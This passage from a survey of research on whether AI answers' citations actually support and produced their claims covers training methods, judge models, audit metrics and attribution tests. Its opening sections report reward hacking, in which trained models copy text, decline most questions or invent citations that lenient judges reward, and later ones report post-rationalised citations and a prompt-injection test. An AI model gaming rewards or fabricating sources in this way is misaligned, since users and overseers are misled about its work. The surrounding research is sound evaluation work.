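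Pham and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They also tried two common defences, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on one set of questions:

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Empty sentences | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct answers (exact match) |
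|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 22% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| GRPO | 99% | 73% | 18% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92% | 39% | 29% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 67% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

An "empty" sentence is one that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Every version of the training increased the share of supported sentences but made the answers less correct. Plain GRPO produced short, copied answers. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined most of the questions.

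One cause of copying is that GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, so it also rewards copied sentences in good answers. Of the sentences whose likelihood GRPO changed, 72% of the copied ones became more likely, as did 76% of the supported ones that the model wrote itself. Pham and colleagues therefore give credit to individual sentences. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence in the group of answers, and does not make a sentence more likely if it fails any of these tests.

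The experiments covered four models and five collections of questions. At the median, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves rose by 46%. Rewarding individual sentences for support without the other two tests also reduced errors, but in nearly every setting the models copied more, wrote less or wrote less informative sentences. The full method avoided these problems, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. However, two model judges that compared whole answers rated the new answers about as good as those from models without this training. The method checks each sentence against all the retrieved passages together, so it doesn't teach a model which passage to cite for each sentence.

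### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

When a model is rewarded for citing sources, an invented reference can score as high as a real one if the judge doesn't open the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that this may help explain why models make up references. If models made up references only because they didn't know the right ones, fabrication should depend only on how hard a citation is to produce. The study tests this by comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training, and by changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed.

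*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example from law, in which the reward encouraged citations and the number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. The most frequent case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which the paper treats as a sign of memorised text. The audit found only 12 case names in 84 answers, some of them cut short by the software, so it can't show how many were invented.

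A judge's instructions can also be lenient. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the prompt for citation precision tells the judge to count a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. A model trained with this standard as its reward would get full credit for a citation that supports only half of a claim.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should measure a judge model's errors before using it as a reward. The researchers prepared a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum, while the cited textbook says it is infinite. Eight judge models assessed 624 pairs of claims and citations for relevance and factual support. The researchers compared the judges' 1,248 decisions with labels that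 six models had proposed and a human had reviewed.

No judge was clearly best on factual support, but judges with similar F1 scores made very different mistakes. F1 combines the share of the citations a judge accepts that are good with the share of all good citations that it accepts. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | F1 for factual support | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
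|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | about 2% |

The more lenient judge would reward roughly one bad citation in seven, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to produce more of the bad citations it accepts. The stricter judge would withhold the reward from almost half the good ones. Leung and colleagues expect a model trained that way to hedge too much or cite too little. The model may also learn less, because if the judge rejects the citations in every answer to a question, the answers all get the same reward and GRPO does not favor any of them.

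The judges were more often too strict than too lenient. They caught at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations but rejected many good citations. All eight also marked fewer sources as relevant than the human reviewers had. This may be partly because the prompt asked both whether a page was on the topic and whether it supported the claim. More expensive judges were not reliably more accurate, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. These results come from one deliberately difficult report, and Leung and colleagues didn't train a model with any of the judges, so the effects on training are predictions.

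Experiments in other fields suggest that the choice of judge matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and its test scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best single judge, but it helped to give more weight to confident judges and leave out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. For citations, leaving out such answers could exclude many of the difficult cases, since the six models that proposed labels for Leung and colleagues disagreed on about 30% of the decisions.

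Developers may not be able to choose a judge by its accuracy alone. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which studies open-ended tasks in general, finds that changing how a judge is used can affect its accuracy and its usefulness in training differently. Developers would also need to train a model with the judge and have people check the model's citations.

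## How often the cited source supports the claim

An answer might have a link after every sentence, with half of the links going to the wrong page, or it might cite two pages correctly and give no evidence for anything else. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures to catch these faults. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations.

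### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. Almost every sentence needs support under their rules, even "The Pope is Catholic", because systems can get simple facts wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. The exceptions are questions to the user and remarks the system makes about itself. A statement passes if its citations together fully support it, according to the test that Rashkin and colleagues devised. Citation recall is then

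$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

For precision, annotators look at each citation separately and decide whether it gives full, partial or no support to its statement:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statements. T_ps is the number that partly support a statement whose citations fully support it together, but not individually. A system can therefore combine facts from two pages without losing points, but it loses points for adding a page that only partly supports a statement when another cited page already fully supports it.

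Take an invented answer about a bridge, with five statements and six citations, A to F:

| Statement | Citations | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | A: the opening year | Yes | A |
| It carries trains and cars. | B, C | B: the trains; C: the cars | Yes | B, C |
| It is made of steel and is 500 metres long. | D, E | D: both facts; E: only the steel | Yes | D |
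| Engineers repaired it in 2015 after a storm. | F | F: the repair in 2015, but no storm | No | None |
| About 40,000 vehicles cross it every day. | None | | No | None |

Three of the five statements pass, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. A and D give full support, and B and C earn credit together, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. E gets no credit because D was enough, and F gets none because its statement fails. The two measures can be combined in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

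$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.63$$

The combined score stays low if either precision or recall is low. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but precision close to zero.

### Human annotators, entailment models and model judges

Liu and colleagues used human annotators to audit four commercial systems in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each system, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the audit shows how much an average can hide:

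| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Without YouChat, which rarely cited anything, average recall would have been 65%. YouChat got the highest ratings for usefulness, and Bing Chat, which had the most precise citations, got the lowest. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question.

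The annotators needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, which makes large audits expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses an entailment model, which is a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the model decides that the text implies statement s, and 0 otherwise. A statement counts towards recall if φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together. A citation c, from the set C of citations attached to s, is irrelevant if

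$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation counts towards precision if its statement passes and the citation isn't irrelevant.

For the bridge, this gives the same 4/6. But suppose a third page in the second row also mentioned the trains. Liu and colleagues would credit all three pages. Under ALCE, neither page about trains would get credit, because removing either one leaves the statement supported. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model can't recognise partial support and that this lowers the precision score.

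The entailment model agreed with human annotators on 85% of judgments about recall and 78% of those about precision. Over a whole set of answers, the errors largely cancelled out. For ChatGPT on one set of questions, recall was 75.3% by the automatic measure and 74.7% by human annotation. The errors no longer cancelled out when the system generated four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised the automatic score by nearly nine percentage points but the human score by fewer than five. Selecting answers by automatic recall favours those the entailment model overrates, and training a model with a lenient judge carries the same risk. On a second set of questions, most of the gain also appeared in the human score.

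ALCE's passages are only a hundred words long, but recent audits have to check claims against whole web pages. Most use a model judge, which can read a long page, follow written instructions about what counts as support, and label claims as contradicted by the source or missing from it. However, the results depend on which judge and instructions are used, as Leung and colleagues showed by comparing eight judges.

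### Dead and invented links

A citation can't support a claim if its link doesn't lead to a page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links that ten systems had produced for 100 research questions. They classed a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, unless the website was only blocking automated visitors. They then searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for evidence that each dead link's page had once existed, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy from any date.

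Between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates of both. Two Claude models with web search invented only about 3% of their links, and more than half of their dead links led to pages that had once existed, as one would expect from a system that searches an index with some outdated entries. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy. These models probably generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results, although the sample included only about 300 to 400 links from each model.

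Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds. But the archive never saved some real pages, and counting these as invented raises the estimates.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. This difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, less than most of the search models. Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect either system, but they suggest that some agents blend parts of several addresses when they combine material from many pages, and that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to links it has visited.

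A second test used questions from experts in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share also varied by subject. For Claude, it was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are much easier to fix than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let the same three models use it to correct their answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The exact rates after correction are uncertain for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, because the paper separately reports that 1.8% and 0.5% of their links were probably invented. Those figures should be lower than the dead-link rates, since invented links are only some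 of the dead ones. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

The largest of the 2026 audits of whether cited sources support the claims covers Google's AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April, using queries trending in the United States. There were 32,608 different queries, as some trended for several days. The searches produced 7,583 overviews, which the researchers saved along with the text of the cited pages.

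A model judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into atomic claims, each containing one fact. It then compared 98,020 claims with the full text the researchers had collected from the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages state the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
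| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

The last three add up to 11.0%, the share of claims that Xu and colleagues report as unsupported. One omitted claim was an overview's statement that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that appeared in none of its sources. One incorrect claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

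Some of the 11% arises because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, so they couldn't check claims that rested on a YouTube video or a Facebook post. If such pages supported every omitted or incorrect claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That is too generous even as a best case, because an incorrect claim that another page supports should become "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Counting only the omitted claims as supported gives about 6.7%.

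Some cited pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the saved pages supported only 48% of claims, probably because the forecasts had been updated in the meantime.

Other features of the audit could make the overviews look better than they are. The judge compared each claim with every page the overview cited, typically about eight, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. Some claims labeled "vague" also had weak support. For example, one overview claimed that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with the usual length of the show, but the claim counted as supported. And when the judge split a sample of overviews into claims, it missed about 17% of the facts, so it never checked them.

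Xu and colleagues had two annotators check 100 of the judge's labels, 20 of each kind. The annotators agreed with 98, including all 60 labels for unsupported claims. With 20 examples of each label, a label with no errors in the sample could still have an error rate of up to about 14%. The annotators also worked from the references the judge had matched to each claim, so they could have missed supporting text that the judge overlooked. Still, most such audits are less well validated.

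The results look worse for whole overviews, which are what readers see. Only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. The errors were concentrated in some overviews. If every overview had 13 claims and each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews would have support for every claim.

The AI company Oumi also analysed AI Overviews in 2026, for the *New York Times*, and counted whole answers. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91% between its two rounds of tests, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their sources also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google disputed the analysis. Xu and colleagues' data are roughly in line with the 40% figure, since 58% of their overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but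 they didn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Oumi's results show that answers can become more accurate while the cited sources support them less often. A better model may get more answers right from its training, or by combining information from several pages, without citing a page that confirms them. More readers then get the right answer, but fewer can check it by following the links.

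### Reports by deep research agents

Audits of deep research agents have found much lower levels of support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models at the consulting firm PwC. Each model ran as an agent with web search and wrote reports with citations. Software paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

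More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 frontier models, more than 80% of citations were on topic, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A cited page can therefore be on the right subject and still not support the claim. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

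In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits. Support for the facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that information overload affects the models, which can still find suitable pages but mix up the facts as the number of sources grows. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents lose or distort evidence as it passes between components.

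The method could also explain part of the decline. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say how much the factual-support judge received. If it had the same limit, it would have rejected accurate citations whenever the evidence came later in the page. This would happen more often if longer searches led the agents to longer documents.

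The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. That citation may apply only to the last sentence, in which case the earlier ones would count as failures. Longer passages between citations would lower the score even if the citations were just as good.

The test's size is another reason for caution. The paper reports 130 questions, but the success rates of all 14 models are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only about 30. The paper also gives no citation counts for the individual points in the second experiment. Claude's decline is fairly steady, but GPT-5.4 drops sharply at the first and last steps, so GPT-5.4's exact figures are less certain than its downward trend. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often people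 agreed with the final version.

An earlier audit looked at more than individual citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, based their measures on problems that users had identified in a previous study. They put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems, and 168 of the questions were about contested issues. The system makes two tables for each answer. In the first, C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j. In the second, F_ij is 1 if source j supports statement i, whether or not the answer cites it there. Two of the eight measures come directly from comparing these tables:

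$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}$$

Accuracy resembles citation precision, but it doesn't count two pages that support a statement only in combination. Thoroughness is the share of the available support that the answer cites. A low thoroughness score isn't always a fault, because a statement that five sources support doesn't need five citations.

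These are the eight measures, with the results from August 2025 for two deep research systems:

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions without statements on both sides | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in very confident language | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 22.5% |
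| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 87.5% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Cases of support that the answer cites | 87.5% | 9.1% |

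The first measure counts one-sided answers, which can still have perfect recall and precision. Each deep research system gave one-sided answers to more than half the debate questions, and Microsoft's Copilot did so for 95%. Many of the questions assumed one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so the systems may have been adopting the user's position. The test is also crude, because it counts an answer as balanced if even one sentence supports the other side.

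The figures for support are less convincing. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but also that 97.5% of its relevant statements weren't supported by any listed source. It is hard to see how both figures could be right. They give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. In a sample of 100, the judge's decisions about support had a correlation with human decisions of only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The large gap between GPT-5 and the other systems may well be real, but these data can't establish how large it is.

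### Why the figures differ so widely

The 2026 audits seem to contradict one another. One found that 89% of claims had support, and another found support for as few as 39% of a frontier model's citations. Much of this difference could come from the unit that each audit counts. The invented answer about the bridge gets very different scores under their rules:

| What the audit counts | Example | Score for the bridge answer |
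|---|---|---|
| Single facts, checked against all the cited pages | Xu and colleagues | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Citations, with credit for pages that support a statement together | Liu and colleagues, precision | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Sentences, checked against their own citations | Liu and colleagues, recall | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Pairs of one sentence and one citation | Onweller and colleagues | 2 of 6 (33%) |
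| Whole answers | Oumi | 0 of 1 |

The sentence about the repair shows why smaller units give higher scores. It fails as a whole because the source doesn't mention a storm, but splitting it into two facts lets one pass. Checking each pair of sentence and page separately lowers the score for the sentence about trains and cars, because its two pages support it only together.

Results also depend on the type of question. Liu and colleagues used the same systems and annotators throughout, yet recall was 63% on Google queries that had a short answer in Wikipedia and 44% on the Oxford essay questions. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, where many claims are dates, scores and names that a page is likely to state directly. Onweller and colleagues' research questions required the agents to combine several sources, and this difference in questions probably explains part of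 the gap between the two audits.

The results can also vary with the judge and its instructions. If 90% of a system's citations were good, the lenient judge in Leung and colleagues' comparison would correctly accept about 74% of all the citations, and the strict one about 48%. Xu and colleagues accepted claims that readers could reasonably infer from the pages, while Onweller and colleagues told their judge to fail any citation it was unsure about.

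So these audits can't show whether Google's overviews cite their sources more reliably than deep research agents do. A comparison would need to give both systems the same questions and score their answers using the same unit and judge, with the full text of the cited pages available.

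## Whether the cited source is what produced the answer

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may have produced the claim from its weights and attached the page afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a document stating that it is Berlin. A language model can name Berlin without any documents, so the answer and the citation look the same whether or not the model used this one.

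Post-rationalisation matters when readers trust that the model worked from a page they can't easily judge themselves, such as a long legal or medical document. It also matters when pages disagree, because a model that settles on an answer and then picks a matching page would give the same answer even if most of the pages contradicted it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The audits of support test only the second condition. Systems that write first and look for sources afterwards fail the third, except where they revise the draft to fit a source. For systems that cite as they write, testing the third condition requires an experiment.

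### Planting words in the wrong document

If a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text to another document shouldn't change the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone states no fact, so adding it gave the model no good reason to cite the altered document.

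When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 12% of cases. This rose to 57% for documents that the system had retrieved but the first answer hadn't cited, and was 55% for documents the first answer had cited for something else. These percentages measure how often the model cites a document with a planted phrase, though they are often read as the share of unfaithful citations. They show that the model places citations partly by matching words, but not that the answers came from its weights, because the original source was still in the input and the model may have read it.

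In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

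Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked, by running the test without the planted words. This mattered for documents that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words, but every time without them, because it repeated its first answer. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the planting caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted statement, so their 55% may suffer less from this problem, but without a control we can't tell how much of it the planting caused.

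For documents that the system had retrieved but the first answer hadn't cited, the citation moved in 14%, 9% and 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues' comparable figure for Command R+ was 57%, but the two studies used different models and phrases. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. Khan and Bhuyan concede that in some of these cases the model may just have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the document it cited now contained the words.

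They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, one would expect this result from a reward that ignores citations.

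### Changing the facts in the documents

A more direct test is to change what the documents say. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages it had received. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original number, which was no longer in its input, that number must have come from its weights.

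On one set of factual questions, the share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen models to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These shares depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
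|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that never used the passages would ignore a false date however far off it was. The increase therefore suggests that in some cases the model processed the passage but rejected its date as implausible. Given the true page, the same model might have relied on it. The first row is probably the best estimate, and even that could be too high. In about a quarter of all its answers, the largest Qwen model gave the false date but also stated the one it had learned and noted that the source seemed wrong.

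Readers can't tell whether an answer came from the model's memory by checking for a citation. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same as for answers taken from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models did no better than chance at picking out the answers from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answering from memory cites a page that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The researchers had removed the true date from every passage, so the cited passage never contained the date in the answer, and a competent checker should have noticed. The result is better evidence that these entailment models handle changed numbers badly.

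Another approach is to look inside the model while it writes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that this is necessary because a model can produce the same text from a document or from memory. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the paper found that in one 8-billion-parameter model, the process that produces citations relies on shallow cues and runs in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

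### Removing parts of the input with ContextCite

These experiments can show whether an answer depended on the documents, but not which sentence in them mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each part of the input by its effect on the answer. The paper distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a contributive method can still find that sentence, even though no source supports the claim.

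ContextCite works as follows:

1. Split the documents into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences to keep. Record the choice as a list v, in which v_i is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Give the model the question and the remaining sentences, and compute f(v), the probability that it would write the original answer word for word. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.
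4. Repeat this with other random subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the original answer from the sentences that stayed in:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The score w_i estimates how much sentence i raises the log-odds of the answer, and b estimates the log-odds with no documents. The method uses log-odds because a sum of scores can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

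With 98 sentences there are far too many subsets to try. ContextCite therefore assumes that only a few sentences matter and fits the scores with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large scores and sets many of them to exactly zero. For n subsets, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)} - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 subsets were enough to score 98 sentences.

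Take an invented document with three sentences. Sentence A is "The bridge opened in 1932", B is "Workers started building it in 1928 and took four years", and C is "Its towers are grey". The model answers "1932" when asked for the year the bridge opened. Suppose that removing sentences has these effects, and that C never makes a difference:

| Sentences left in | Probability of "1932" | Log-odds |
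|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 10% | −2.2 |
| B only | 25% | −1.1 |
| A only | 90% | 2.2 |
| A and B | 96% | 3.3 |

Apart from a little shrinkage due to the penalty, the fitted model is

$$\text{log-odds} = -2.2 + 4.4\,v_A + 1.1\,v_B + 0\,v_C$$

So A contributed most to the answer, B contributed a little, and C contributed nothing.

A simpler method would remove one sentence at a time from the full document, but this can miss a cause when two sentences contain the same fact. Suppose B also gave the year, so that either sentence alone made the answer 90% likely and both together made it 91% likely. Removing only A or only B would hardly change the probability, so both would seem irrelevant. ContextCite's random subsets sometimes leave out both, so it would give each a score of about 2.3.

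In tests on two small models with three sets of tasks, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. When someone had planted instructions in a document to take control of the answer, ContextCite ranked that text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to also reveal when a model answers from memory, because no part of the input should then get a high score. But the scores can also be low when the model did use the document. If the model would say "1932" with 95% probability without any document, removing A barely changes that probability, even if the model relied on A when it was there. When Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method did no better than chance at distinguishing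 answers from memory from other answers, although they had only 35 answers from memory to test it on.

We also can't assume that a model answered from memory just because it could have. In the same experiment, the model could produce the original number without documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, and the best ones measure how much the documents change the model's probabilities at the exact word in question. But when they used such a signal to flag answers from memory, fewer than half the flags were right.

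### Tracing an answer to the training data

When an answer comes from the model's weights, the documents in its input can't explain it, because the answer originated somewhere in the training data.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to name the document from which it had learned a fact. They invented 100,000 documents about fictitious people and gave each document an identifier. One document describes four people, including Lora Johnston, who works at Microsoft Teams, and its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", comes from their surnames. The researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents with the identifiers included. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the documents and add the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

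When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned the facts but couldn't name the source of a single fact. It did much better when the identifier followed every sentence, answering 89% of the test questions correctly. Its first choice of identifier was right for 47% of those answers, or 40% when the identifiers were random numbers. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version added less text by using the identifier once, but had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

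Each fact appeared in only one of the invented documents, so a correct identifier pointed to where the model had learned it. On the web, thousands of pages may repeat a fact, and naming one of them doesn't show that the model learned the fact there. The model also generates the identifier as text, so it could be a plausible guess like any other citation. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers, and trained the model to go from content to identifier and from identifier to content. This setting is more realistic, but it doesn't solve the problem of repeated facts.

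Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models for exact matches with an answer, rather than asking the model for a source. For the largest of these models, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tool finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. The process takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers have sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary.

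In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found pages with the same words. In another, a phrase from the model's Tolkien-style story also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. Such a match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document or wouldn't have written them without it. The developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it, since a page can contain the same words and still be wrong.

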